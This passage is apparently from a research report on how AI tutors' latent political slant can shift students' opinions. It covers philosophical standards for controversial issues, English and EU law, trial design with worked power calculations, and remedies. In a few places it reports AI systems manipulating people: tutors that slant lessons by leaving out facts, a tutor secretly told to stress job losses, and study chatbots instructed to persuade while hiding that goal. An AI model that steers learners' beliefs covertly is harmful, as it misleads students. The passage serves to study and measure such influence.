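The Chinese textbooks are probably a reasonable guide to what several years of consistent, deliberate slant could do. An effect of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations is more plausible than the figure obtained by multiplying a single lesson's effect by the number of lessons. Latent slant in a tutor that nobody has told to persuade should have a smaller effect, and possibly no measurable one, judging by the economics courses.

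A small average shift can still change many people's positions. If opinion is evenly split and follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations raises support from 50% to 56%. Among the million students that El Salvador and xAI originally planned to reach, that would be about 60,000 changed positions. No single student or teacher would notice, because the shift is far smaller than the normal day-to-day variation in a student's answers.

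How far an AI tutor's influence adds up also depends on whether its slant stays the same. The students in China had one set of politics textbooks for three years. A pupil who uses an AI tutor throughout secondary school will probably use many successive models, since developers now replace them several times a year, and a new system prompt can change the explanations overnight. If one version leans against rent control and the next leans in favour, their effects will partly cancel. If the versions all lean the same way, perhaps because they were trained on much the same text, the tutor will be more like the textbooks. Auditing a single version isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so anyone worried about accumulation would have to repeat the audit with each update and compare the slant's direction as well as its size.

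## Which belief changes count as a fault

Lessons are supposed to change what people think, so a shift in a student's opinion is not a fault in itself. Suppose two students, Ana and Beth, each have a lesson about the city with 10,000 rented flats, and each student's support for rent caps falls from 60 out of 100 to 45. Ana supported a cap because she assumed it would help newcomers find a flat. She learns that newcomers now search for four months instead of two and that tenants in capped flats save $200 a month, and she decides that the longer searches matter more to her. Beth's lesson covers the longer searches but leaves out the savings. Most people would say that Ana learned something and that Beth's lesson was unfair.

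Beth may have reasoned just as well as Ana. Suppose she first thought there was a 30% chance that caps leave renters as a group worse off (odds of 3 to 7). If the facts in her lesson are twice as likely if this is true as if it is false, they should raise her odds to 6 to 7, or 46%. If the facts the tutor left out are half as likely if it is true, learning them too would have brought her back to 30%. In that case, she drew the right conclusion from what she was told, and the fault lies in the tutor's choice of facts.

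Calling a selection unfair requires a view of what a fair lesson contains, which depends on whether the tutor should teach an answer or leave the question open. The simplest rule, proposed by Charles Bailey in 1971, is to treat a question as controversial whenever people disagree about it. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, points out that this rule would make the Holocaust a fair topic for debate, because some people deny it. In 2014, eighth-graders in California had to examine whether the Holocaust had happened or was propaganda.

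### Reasonable disagreement

In 1981 the philosopher Robert Dearden proposed a stricter rule, now called the epistemic criterion, under which a question counts as controversial only if people can hold opposing views on it without either view being "contrary to reason". He used "reason" to mean the public knowledge, standards of evidence and methods of checking that people have developed so far. A question can therefore stop being controversial as these develop, as happened with questions about the far side of the moon.

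Michael Hand defended the criterion in 2008. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, finds two main arguments in Hand's work. The first is that if teachers stay neutral on a question that the evidence has settled, students will conclude that agreement, not evidence, justifies belief. The second is that if a teacher persuades students of an answer to a question that the evidence leaves open, the teacher must have used something besides evidence, and persuading students that way is indoctrination.

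Tillson rejects both arguments. Following Warnick and Smith, he argues that students who get no answer may think the teacher wants them to work it out. He adds that evidence can make a belief reasonable without making the opposite belief unreasonable, so a teacher could persuade students of one side using only good reasons. He still defends the criterion for claims that are harmful to get wrong, such as the claim that smoking causes cancer.

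Tillson's later version, in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (2023), is easier to apply to a tutor. He argues that schools should promote confidence in proportion to the evidence. A tutor would fail this standard if it sounded as sure that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs as it did that dinosaurs existed, even if both claims were true.

### Live politics and fair treatment

In *Excerpts from The Political Classroom*, Hess and McAvoy would teach a political issue as open if it appears on ballots or in courts, party platforms, legislatures or political movements. They reason that students are future citizens who will have to deal with the disputes their society actually has, including those in which some people argue badly.

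A fact doesn't become an open question just because a politician denies it. Diana Hess told Kappan, an education magazine, that whether humans are causing climate change is a settled empirical question, while what to do about it is an open policy question.

If a teacher does present a question as open, Hess and McAvoy think she must not steer students towards an answer. Jordan (2021), in *Engaging controversy in the classroom*, recounts their example of Joel Kushner, who had his students deliberate on whether US military intelligence should use torture. Kushner later concluded that the materials he had chosen steered the class towards rejecting it. Hess and McAvoy think it was wrong to steer the class, whether or not the conclusion was right. A tutor that asks "What do you think?" after the one-sided lesson on rent control does much the same thing.

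Researchers found no evidence that classes moved towards their teachers' political views. But 23% of students thought they were likely to change their views to match a teacher's, and these students were more often from poorer families and knew less about politics. They were only predicting their own behaviour, but if they are right, a slanted AI tutor would treat students unequally, because it would have the most influence on those least able to notice the slant.

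The main weakness of the political criterion is that a determined movement can reopen almost any policy question by campaigning on it. Hess and McAvoy acknowledge that teachers will still need judgement.

### Indoctrination and the ability to revise a belief

Other philosophers would ask how the student now holds her belief. On Hand's account, indoctrination means implanting beliefs so that people hold them without regard to evidence. A student could be indoctrinated with a true belief, which she would keep even if the evidence came to count against it. *On the Special Epistemic Obligations of the Educator* (Standley, 2025) describes the opposite aim, that students be open to revising their beliefs when the evidence requires it.

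Philosophers disagree about whether indoctrination depends on the teacher's intention, the method or the result. This matters for AI tutors because, if indoctrination requires intention, latent slant could hardly ever count. The slant can arise without anyone wanting it, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything.

Tillson objects to judging fault by intention even for human teachers, because two teachers could then act identically and only one be at fault. He thinks it is wrong to act in ways suited to imparting a belief on which reasonable people can disagree, whatever the teacher intends, and he counts negligence as a kind of wrongdoing. Some of his examples are small gestures, such as nodding at one student's answer and raising an eyebrow at another's. An AI tutor might do something similar by writing "Exactly!" after one opinion and "Let's look at that again" after another.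 By this reasoning, a company that never checked its tutor for such habits could be at fault for their effects.

But a test based only on the ability to revise would miss what was wrong with Beth's lesson. Beth isn't indoctrinated, because she would reconsider as soon as someone told her about the $200, but her open-mindedness doesn't help her if nobody tells her.

### Three questions compared

The table applies each standard to a scientific fact, a policy dispute and a moral dispute:

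| Question | Epistemic criterion | Political criterion | Ability to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are humans causing climate change? | Teach as true | Teach as true, although some politicians deny it | Teach as true, with the evidence |
| Should a city cap rents? | Leave open if informed people can reasonably disagree | Leave open while it is a live political issue | Teaching an answer is acceptable if students can examine and reject it |
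| Are same-sex relationships morally wrong? | According to Hand, teach that they are not | Depends on the country and the year | Teaching an answer is acceptable if students can examine and reject it |

Climate science poses little difficulty for the epistemic and political criteria. On rent caps, the two criteria lead to the same lesson for different reasons, but they could later require different lessons. If the evidence showed that caps harmed everyone, including the tenants they are meant to protect, a tutor following the epistemic criterion would teach that caps are a mistake. A tutor following the political criterion would teach the evidence as settled but keep the policy question open for as long as parties campaigned on it.

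The moral question now divides them. Hand treats it as settled in a 2007 article that Petrovic (2016) cites. Hess and McAvoy wrote in 2015 that the related question of whether gay marriage should be legal was moving from open to settled in the United States. Some teachers in their study already taught it as settled and likened opposition to gay marriage to racism. Bertucio notes that opponents of gay marriage saw declaring the question settled as just another move in the dispute.

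The political criterion depends on place, which is harder to manage for an AI tutor than for a teacher in one town. Under that criterion, the same chatbot should leave the legal status of gay marriage open in a country whose parliament is debating it and treat it as settled in a neighbouring country. Under the epistemic criterion, students in both countries would get the same lesson, but the developer would in effect decide a moral question for both.

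The most useful standard for judging incidental belief change probably combines parts of all three. On an open question, a change is a fault in the lesson if it depends on the tutor withholding a relevant reason, overstating its confidence or favouring one side in its responses to the student. By this standard, Beth's change is a fault and Ana's is not, whether or not rent caps are a good idea.

### The objection that no explanation is neutral

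Anyone explaining rent control has to start somewhere, choose some words over others and leave out most facts. If every departure from neutrality counted as a fault, every lesson would have one. But a lesson that mentions both the $200 savings and the longer searches is still fairer than one that mentions only the searches, and a landlord and a tenant could agree on that.

The Department for Education's *Political impartiality in schools*, the official guidance for England, uses this more modest idea of balance. Teachers need not present every view or give each one equal time. They should be "fair and dispassionate" and, where practical, present at least two significantly different perspectives, so three versions of the landlords' case would not be enough.

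Bertucio makes a more serious objection, drawing on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. People in moral disputes often start from premises that can't be measured against each other, such as individual rights and religious duty. If so, someone who calls a moral view "contrary to reason" may only be stating a preference, and in practice the majority or the loudest group will decide which questions are open. Hand replies that conscientious people have reached rational agreement on many questions, including some about which moral reasons are good. Bertucio thinks the disputes over abortion, euthanasia and torture show otherwise. Hand still defends the criterion in *Revisited* (2025).

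Dearden anticipated this problem. He accepted that serious people can disagree about whether a question is controversial, but remarked that everyone agrees that many questions are controversial. An audit of slant can begin with those questions. For the rest, the auditor has to make a moral judgement, and should publish it so that others can object.

### The objection that balance misleads

A tutor that gave climate scientists and climate change deniers equal space would leave students less well informed than one that just explained the science. Even raising a question can do harm. Tillson warns that asking whether the Holocaust happened, in a class where everyone knows that it did, creates doubt.

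This is a strong objection to balancing every question, but a weak one when the question is open. The English guidance makes this distinction for climate change. Schools need not present unsubstantiated claims that humans aren't changing the climate, but they should teach possible solutions in a balanced way, because political parties and campaign groups disagree about them.

Many lessons contain both kinds of question. Most academic economists reject some popular beliefs about the benefits of rent control, and a tutor shouldn't hide that to seem balanced. It can report what economists think happens to the supply of flats and how sure they are. But their agreement about supply doesn't answer the separate question of whether shorter searches for newcomers are worth higher rents for existing tenants.

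Warnick and Smith suggest another way to avoid false balance, which they call soft-directive teaching. The teacher says which position seems most reasonable and why, and asks students to consider how it might be wrong. Tillson worries that students would then hear well-established facts and personal opinions in the same tone. This seems a particular risk with chatbots, because the model in Wu and colleagues' experiment rarely expressed uncertainty unless prompted to.

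### Impartiality law in English schools

Sections 406 and 407 of the Education Act 1996 make some of these ideas legal duties. Section 406, headed "political indoctrination", requires schools to forbid the promotion of partisan political views in the teaching of any subject. Section 407 requires them to take reasonably practicable steps to ensure that pupils get a balanced presentation of opposing views when political issues come to their attention. The wording goes back to a 1986 Act, according to the 2007 judgment published by the National Archives. These sections cover schools run with local authorities. Similar rules apply to independent schools through regulations and to most academies through their funding agreements.

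That judgment came from a challenge to the government's distribution of Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* to schools. The government accepted that the film presented political views, as the New Law Journal reports, so the argument was about what "partisan" and the duty of balance meant. Mr Justice Burton took "partisan" to mean one-sided. He allowed schools to show the film with revised teachers' notes that put its one-sided passages in context. Schools may therefore use one-sided material as long as they don't promote the views in it.

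Section 407 fits unintended influence fairly well, because its wording does not depend on what the school or the teacher intended. Section 406 is less clear, since "promotion" suggests a purpose. The Department for Education interprets the word broadly. In its guidance, last updated in March 2025, the department says promotion can include "presenting partisan political views as undisputed factual accounts" and warns about promoting views inadvertently. But the government told Parliament that the guidance is non-statutory (UK Parliament, *Political Impartiality in Schools*, 2022), and a court could read the section more narrowly.

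Both sections concern what schools present, so a slanted lesson could breach them and a balanced lesson would be lawful, regardless of what pupils end up believing.

The duties also fall on schools, not AI companies. Under the guidance, schools remain responsible for what outside organisations tell their pupils, and presumably also for what an AI tutor tells them if the school assigns it. The guidance also advises teachers to review resources thoroughly before using them, which is hardly possible with a live chatbot. It does not cover further education colleges or universities, and the duties don't apply when a pupil chooses to use a chatbot at home.

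### Rules for AI products

England also has standards for AI products in schools and colleges. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* was updated on 19 January 2026 to include a section on manipulation. It states that products should not use "manipulative or persuasive strategies", such as flattery, misleading the user and showing absolute or unjustified confidence. A product could do any of these without anyone planning it, so the standards cover some unintended influence. Under the standards, developers should also test new versions before release.

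However, the standards have no rule on political balance. A tutor that presented a disputed forecast of job losses as certain would probably fail them, while one that calmly left out the tenants' savings might pass. The standards are also expectations rather than legislation, although the department tells schools to always follow them in its staff training materials, updated in May 2026.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its ban on manipulation is much narrower. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

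- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" mean that a company need not have aimed to distort anyone's behaviour, and the Act's preamble adds that it need not have intended the harm. An accidentally slanted lesson would still usually fall outside the ban, because slant from training data is hard to describe as a purposefully manipulative technique. A companion rule protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, but it also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. The student who went from 62 to 47 on the minimum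 wage has so far made no decision. Even the restaurant chain that secretly instructs its homework tutor to emphasise job losses might escape the ban, since a regulator would have to show that the students' new opinions led to harmful decisions.

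## How to measure unintended belief change in learners

Auditors can judge whether a lesson is fair by reading it, but researchers need a trial with learners to find out whether it changes anyone's beliefs. Some trials of AI tutors have been large enough to detect such a change, but the researchers asked students about other things.

### What tutor benchmarks and trials measure now

*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models, built around 48 ways a tutor can harm learning. These include "biased or one-sided claims" and the fluency illusion, which correspond to the first two links between a slanted lesson and a changed opinion. But the test problems come from mathematics, physics and chemistry, and the benchmark scores the tutor's replies without involving any learners.

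The results support testing tutors in long conversations. Failures of teaching method rose from an average of 17.7% in single replies to 77.8% in conversations with several turns. The simulated students in those conversations pushed the tutor a little further towards bad teaching with each message, so these failures are probably less common in ordinary lessons.

In a 2025 competition, over 50 teams built programs to grade tutors' replies to students' mistakes in mathematics. Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*, list the four teaching abilities the programs had to grade: recognising the mistake, saying where it is, giving useful guidance and making clear what the student should do next. A tutor could do all four perfectly and still give a one-sided account of a topic such as rent control.

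Studies with real learners usually don't measure opinions either, and few even measure learning. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 10 directly measured how much people learned, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

The largest recent trial involved 7,200 students in 55 classes. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) report in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* that AI tools designed by the instructors raised scores in supervised exams by 0.32 standard deviations. The other two planned outcomes, engagement and satisfaction, did not change detectably. The researchers also surveyed students at the end of the course, but only in the classes with AI, so even if they had asked about politics, they would have had no comparison group.

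Those were mostly courses in applied mathematics and data analysis, but other trials have covered subjects with more contested questions. At the University of Maryland, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses, which included social science. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the assistant lowered students' engagement and grades. Georgia State University tested a chatbot in its two largest introductory lecture courses, political science and economics. *An AI Teaching Assistant Boosted College Students' Success* (Education Week, 2023) reports that the chatbot improved grades and completion. A few survey questions at the start and end of either trial could have produced the first direct evidence on incidental belief change in real courses.

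Some researchers measure more than grades. Ennion (2025), in *How can we… examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors*, describes an experiment in which 150 sixth-form students worked on hard mathematics problems with a human teacher, an AI tutor or the open internet. She recorded their effort, perseverance and willingness to take on difficult questions. Researchers could record students' opinions just as easily, though mathematics would be a poor subject for studying changes in them.

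### A trial in an economics course

Suppose students are about to study price ceilings with an AI tutor, and researchers want to know whether the lessons will change opinions the course doesn't set out to teach.

The researchers first choose which off-target beliefs to measure. Some should be close to the lesson, such as whether the city should cap rents, and some a step further away, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. Others should be unrelated to it, such as whether 16-year-olds should vote. The distant questions show how far any influence spreads. They also help reveal problems with the survey, because if views on the voting age move as much as views on rents, the economics lesson probably isn't the reason. The researchers publish their choices and planned analysis before collecting data, so they can't later pick out whichever belief happened to move.

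Each belief needs several questions, because single answers are unreliable. Some should be worded for a position and some against it, because some people agree with almost anything. The researchers mix these questions into a general survey about student life, with items on sleep, sport and the canteen. Students take the survey a week or two before the lesson, so they are less likely to connect it with the lesson.

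A computer then assigns students to groups at random. If students chose their own groups, the groups would differ from the start. Corbett and Tangen found that people who were more familiar with AI gave up less of their belief in a psychology myth, whichever lesson they had. If such people had all chosen the AI tutor, the tutor would have looked less effective than it was.

Students answer the opinion questions again straight after the lesson, before the quiz on price ceilings, because the quiz would rehearse the lesson's arguments. The researchers repeat the survey four and twelve weeks later, since much of the shift from a single conversation with AI seems to fade within weeks. This schedule is practical. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a trial that paid people to stop using AI assistants, measured every outcome beforehand and at the end, and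 the main ones again two weeks later.

If T₀ and T₁ are the tutored group's average opinion before and after the lesson, and C₀ and C₁ are the same averages for a comparison group, then

effect = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Suppose average agreement that rent caps do more harm than good rises from 52 to 56 out of 100 in the tutored group, and from 52 to 53 in a comparison group that studied something else. The comparison group's one-point rise might come from a news story about rents or from answering the same question twice. Either could have affected the tutored group too, so the effect is 4 − 1 = 3 points. With a standard deviation of 25, that is an effect size of d = 0.12.

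### What each comparison group is for

Those 3 points could come from the facts in the lesson, the way the tutor explained them or a slant. To separate these causes, the trial needs more groups. Imagine the following results for the same statement about rent caps:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson on price ceilings | 52 | 53 | +1 |
| Plain list of facts | 52 | 53.5 | +1.5 |
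| Human-written lesson | 52 | 54 | +2 |
| AI tutor | 52 | 56 | +4 |

The students without a lesson on price ceilings could spend the time on photosynthesis with the same tutor, so that they have also used a chatbot. The list gives every fact that people on both sides of the dispute want in a fair lesson, in neutral words. The human-written lesson explains those facts, and raters from the left, centre and right have judged it to be balanced. Subtracting one change from another then gives:

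- facts: list minus no lesson, 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 points
- delivery: human-written lesson minus list, 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 points
- slant: AI tutor minus human-written lesson, 4 − 2 = 2 points

The figure for slant is correct only if the tutor and the human-written lesson explain equally well. They may well not, because the tutor can answer questions. A fifth group could use the same tutor with instructions to cover the whole list evenly, after raters have confirmed that it does. If these students move by 2.5 points, slant accounts for 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 points, and the difference in delivery accounts for the other 0.5.

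The slant measured this way includes omissions, such as not mentioning that tenants in capped flats save $200 a month. The half-point effect of the facts may be learning rather than slant.

Researchers have already used parts of this design. The UK trial of Google's LearnLM in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* compared pupils who got only a written hint with pupils who got help from a human tutor or a supervised AI tutor. Pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 56.2% of the time after a written hint, 60.7% after human tutoring, and 66.2% after supervised AI tutoring. The researchers could also have asked these pupils about their opinions.

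Researchers can also remove one feature of the AI at a time. The experiment on conspiracy beliefs in *Just the facts* included a chatbot that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, and it was much less effective than the standard version. Another chatbot could give relevant facts but wasn't told to persuade. It lowered belief by 11.6 points out of 100, not detectably less than the standard version. This result is relevant to tutoring because a tutor also gives facts without trying to persuade, though most facts about a conspiracy theory count against it.

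Students may react to the idea of an AI tutor as well as to what it writes. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), the same human tutor taught computer science students in two sessions, but the students believed that an AI taught one of the sessions. A trial of belief change could use this method to test whether students are less guarded with an AI.

A group that gets no lesson on the subject is easy to leave out, but without one, a study comparing two texts can't show which of them changed people's beliefs. Xu and colleagues included such a group in their search experiment. Shu and colleagues did not, so they couldn't tell a slant in GPT-4o's summaries from one in Wikipedia's.

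### Crossing slant with fluency

None of these groups shows whether clear explanations make slant more persuasive. For that, researchers could write four lessons, balanced or slanted and clear or clumsy, and randomly assign each student to one of them. Suppose the lessons shift opinion by these amounts, compared with no lesson on the subject:

| | Clumsy | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | +1 | +1 |
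| Slanted | +2 | +4 |

In the clumsy lessons, slant adds 2 − 1 = 1 point. In the clear ones, it adds 4 − 1 = 3 points. The difference between these two numbers is called the interaction:

interaction = (4 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 2 points

An interaction of 2 would mean that clarity makes slant more persuasive, as the fluency explanation predicts. If slant added 2 points in both kinds of lesson, the interaction would be zero, and students would be responding to the one-sided selection of facts or wording regardless of how easy the lesson was to follow.

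A clumsy lesson that teaches as much as the clear one is hard to write. In one of the lecture experiments, students learned less from a halting speaker. Students who remember fewer facts from the clumsy lesson may be less persuaded just because they missed some of the arguments. The researchers should therefore revise the lessons until small test groups get similar quiz scores from both but still rate the clear one as easier to follow. Both versions should also be the same length, since people trust longer explanations more.

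Fixed texts would work better here than a live tutor, because a student who finds an explanation confusing can ask a chatbot to explain it again, and a good answer would make the clumsy lesson clear.

### How many students a trial needs

*Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* gives the standard formula for the number of people in each of two groups:

n = 2σ² (z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

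Here δ is the difference that the trial should be able to detect and σ is the standard deviation. A 5% two-sided test means accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and it makes z₁ equal to 1.96. Power is the chance of detecting an effect that is really there, and 80% power makes z₂ equal to 0.84. Since d is δ divided by σ, the formula becomes

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² = 15.68 / d²

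Each group needs 15.68 / 0.0196 = 800 people to detect the d = 0.14 that Shu and colleagues found with default history summaries, and about 13,600 to detect the d = 0.034 from the eight-week covert persuasion experiment. The second effect is about a quarter the size of the first but needs 17 times as many people, because the formula divides by d squared.

A pre-test reduces the number of students a trial needs. If students' opinions before and after have a correlation of ρ, and the analysis adjusts for the earlier answers, the trial needs only 1 − ρ² times as many students as it would without a pre-test. With ρ = 0.8, that is 36%. The researchers could instead subtract each student's earlier score from the later one, as in the formula for the effect, but they would then need 2 × (1 − ρ) times as many, or 40%. The choice matters more when unreliable answers lower the correlation. If ρ is only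 0.4, subtraction requires 20% more students than having no pre-test, while adjustment still saves 16%. *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means* (Clifton, Birks and Clifton, 2018) compares such methods using the results of a real trial.

Assigning whole classes has the opposite effect. Classmates share a teacher and often a neighbourhood, so their opinions tend to be alike, and 25 students from one class provide less information than 25 from different classes. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in opinions that lies between classes. If it is 0.05, the required number of students rises by a factor of

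1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2

| Effect to detect | No pre-test | Pre-test (ρ = 0.8) | Pre-test, whole classes of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.14 | 800 per group | 290 | 630 |
| d = 0.034 | 13,600 | 4,900 | 10,700 |

A group of 630 students is about 25 classes, which a large university or school district could provide. Detecting the smaller effect would require more than 400 classes in each group.

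By this formula, Shu and colleagues' experiment had only about a 58% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.14, assuming its four groups were equal in size. The eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, assuming three equal groups, had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.12, or 0.07 with a pre-test that correlated at 0.8 with the outcome. Their estimate is smaller than either, so we can't tell from the experiment whether covert persuasion had a tiny effect or none.

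Some classes in the trial by Li and colleagues took part in more than one term, which made 67 groups averaging about 107 students each. With the same intraclass correlation, the multiplier would be 6.3. Even so, 7,200 students and a good pre-test would have been enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.10.

The interaction in the slant and fluency experiment is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences, and each adds its own random error. Each of the four groups therefore needs twice as many people as the basic formula gives. Without a pre-test, detecting an interaction of 0.14 requires 1,600 people per group, or 6,400 in total, and detecting one half that size requires 25,600 in total.

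Students who ignore the tutor also lower the measured effect. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, about three in ten students with access to AI never used it. If that happened here, an effect of 0.14 among users would shrink to about 0.10 across the group, and the trial would need twice as many students to detect it.

### False alarms and misses

Surveying students' opinions before a lesson can itself change how the lesson affects them. A student who has just answered questions about rent caps may pay more attention when the tutor mentions rents. Subtracting the comparison group's change doesn't solve this, because those students never have the lesson that the survey primed them for. In 1949, the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed leaving out the first survey for a random part of each group. If the lesson appears to shift students by 3 points when they took that survey and by 1 point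 when they didn't, the survey caused much of the 3-point shift.

Opposite shifts can cancel out in the average. If a lesson moves half the students 10 points towards rent caps and the other half 10 points away, the average change is zero, but the changes would be more spread out than in the comparison group. For example, if individual answers normally change with a standard deviation of 15 points, these shifts would raise it to √(15² + 10²), or about 18. The researchers should also plan to analyse initial supporters and opponents separately. They need to compare each group with similar students in the comparison group, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. Counting belief switches as well as shifts would show whether anyone changed sides.

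When a study measures many outcomes, some will seem to change by chance. If researchers test 20 unrelated beliefs at the 5% level and the tutor affects none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. They can choose one belief in advance as the main outcome and correct the results for the rest. Shu and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with rising thresholds. For 20 tests, these are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and so on up to 0.05. The last p-value below its threshold counts as a finding, and so do all the smaller ones. On average, no more than 5% of the findings should then be false alarms.

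Dropout can distort the comparison if different kinds of students leave each group. A student who felt the tutor was pushing a political view might skip the final survey, and the trial would lose the students who matter most. The trial of giving up AI used weights to check for this problem. Suppose 80% of the tutored students who initially supported rent caps take the final survey, but only 50% of those who opposed them do. Each remaining supporter then counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 students, and each remaining opponent as 1 / 0.5 = 2. Weights can correct only for differences that the researchers measured beforehand, and they can't make up for a very low response rate. In the LearnLM trial of 165 pupils, the researchers received 27 student responses to the survey afterwards.

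Refusing consent has a similar effect. In the trial by Li and colleagues, an average of 79.4% of students agreed to share their data. The analysis of individual scores left out students in the AI classes who refused, but kept everyone in the comparison classes. Class averages, which included all students, showed a smaller but still positive effect of 0.26 standard deviations, so the missing students probably don't explain the improvement. Opinion surveys can't be checked this way, because a class average can't include answers that students never gave.

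Finally, the tutor may change during the trial. Companies update their models, and one instructor in the same trial reported changing the prompt several times. That is a sensible way to improve a tutor, but researchers measuring slant need to know which version they tested. They should use a fixed model version and system prompt if the supplier allows it, and save every conversation. If they can't fix the version, they can at least teach all the groups during the same weeks, audit the tutor's output after each update and report the results for each version separately.

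### Showing that a tutor has no meaningful effect

A small trial that finds no significant change is weak evidence that a tutor doesn't influence opinions. A trial with 50 students, for example, would probably miss an effect of 0.14. A company might still announce, based on such a trial, that its tutor has no influence. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that researchers often make this mistake.

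No trial can show that an effect is exactly zero, but it can show that the effect is too small to matter. Researchers first have to choose the smallest effect worth caring about, before they see the results. In medicine, patients' experience can sometimes guide that choice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain, where patients start to feel "slightly better" after a change of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. Students usually can't feel a small change in their opinions, so tutoring trials have no such guide. In *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, researchers who also lacked one set the threshold at d = 0.10.

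In an equivalence test with limits of −0.10 and +0.10, researchers check whether the effect is significantly above the lower limit and significantly below the upper one. If it is both, they can treat the effect as practically zero. A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits.

Suppose a trial with 800 students per group and no pre-test finds an effect of 0.02, with a 90% interval from −0.062 to +0.102. The interval includes zero, so the effect isn't significant, but it extends slightly past 0.10, so the researchers can't claim equivalence. With a pre-test that correlated at 0.8 with the post-test, the interval would shrink to −0.03 to +0.07, and the researchers could claim equivalence.

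A result can also pass both kinds of test. If the estimate is 0.05 and the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.08, the tutor almost certainly has an effect, but the effect is within the limits. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, which reports experiments on repeated opinions, calls such effects "too small to care about".

Whether a shift of 0.10 is too small to matter depends on how many people use the tutor. In an evenly split class of 25, it would move about one student to the other side, but a government that gives the same tutor to a million pupils might want a limit of 0.05. If the true effect is zero, an equivalence test with 80% power needs about 1,700 students per group for limits of ±0.10 and 6,900 for ±0.05. A good pre-test would reduce these numbers to about 620 and 2,500.

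One published result would have met the wider limit of 0.10. Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether models' latent slant changed people's minds in natural chats, and the 90% interval, converted to effect sizes, was roughly −0.09 to +0.07. They hadn't set that limit in advance, and their participants weren't taking lessons, so the result doesn't establish that any tutor's effect falls within it. But it shows that a trial of practical size can rule out all but small effects.

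### Consent and debriefing for minors

A school trial that measures pupils' political opinions would need permission from parents and agreement from the pupils. In the United States, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment requires written parental consent before a school can make pupils answer questions about their political beliefs in a survey funded by the Department of Education. For other surveys on these topics, schools that receive the department's money must generally inform parents and let them opt their children out. Data protection law in the UK and the EU gives political opinions special protection. Teachers should never see an individual pupil's answers.

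Telling pupils exactly what the trial is for would make them wary and could remove the effect. The researchers can truthfully say that they are studying how people learn with AI and what pupils think about various issues, and promise a full explanation at the end. They can give parents the full explanation at the start and ask them not to share it until the trial is over. Some will share it anyway, but that is better than asking parents to agree to something they don't know about.

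I think experiments with deliberately slanted lessons should use only adults. Debriefing might not fully undo a change in belief, and in England a school that assigned such lessons might breach its legal duties on political balance. A trial with minors can instead compare the tutor a school already uses with a version that raters judged more balanced. No pupil then gets a worse lesson than usual, and the difference between the groups still measures the effect of the tutor's slant.

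Pupils who refuse to take part shouldn't lose out. Li and colleagues gave all students in a class the same access to AI, whether or not they agreed to share their data, and the comparison classes could add AI a term later. A school trial could do the same and let any pupil skip the opinion questions without giving a reason.

The debriefing should come after the last survey, or immediately if the conversations reveal something seriously misleading. Pupils should see which facts their lesson left out, read the balanced version and have a chance to discuss it with a teacher, because a general statement that the lesson "may have been biased" wouldn't help much. They and their parents should be able to withdraw the pupil's data once they know what the trial measured.

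## What reduces unintended influence

A company that finds slant in its tutor can change what the tutor writes, tell students more about the tutor, or give them something to do with the explanation. These remedies act on different links between a slanted lesson and a changed opinion, and researchers have tested only some of them on beliefs:

| Remedy | Link it acts on | What researchers measured |
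|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rule | Slant in the explanation | Belief in conspiracy theories |
| Covering both sides | Slant in the explanation | Changes of opinion, ratings of answers |
| Human review | Slant in the explanation | Mathematics learning, errors and harm |
| Metacognitive feedback | Feeling of understanding | Requests for answers, fractions test |
| Warning or statement of intent | Acceptance as true | Political attitudes |
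| Exercise on how AI works | Acceptance as true | Payments and hotel choices |
| Arguing the other side | Changed attitude | Political opinions |
| Correction afterwards | Persistence | Belief in conspiracy theories |

In nearly all the experiments on beliefs, the AI argued for a side. The same remedies may work less well against accidental slant, because it is harder for a student to notice.

### Labels and statements of intent

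Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether such a label protects people (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They had 1,500 UK adults discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot instructed to argue for a set position, persuade with facts and hide that goal. About a third of the participants saw no notice, and a third saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. The rest saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

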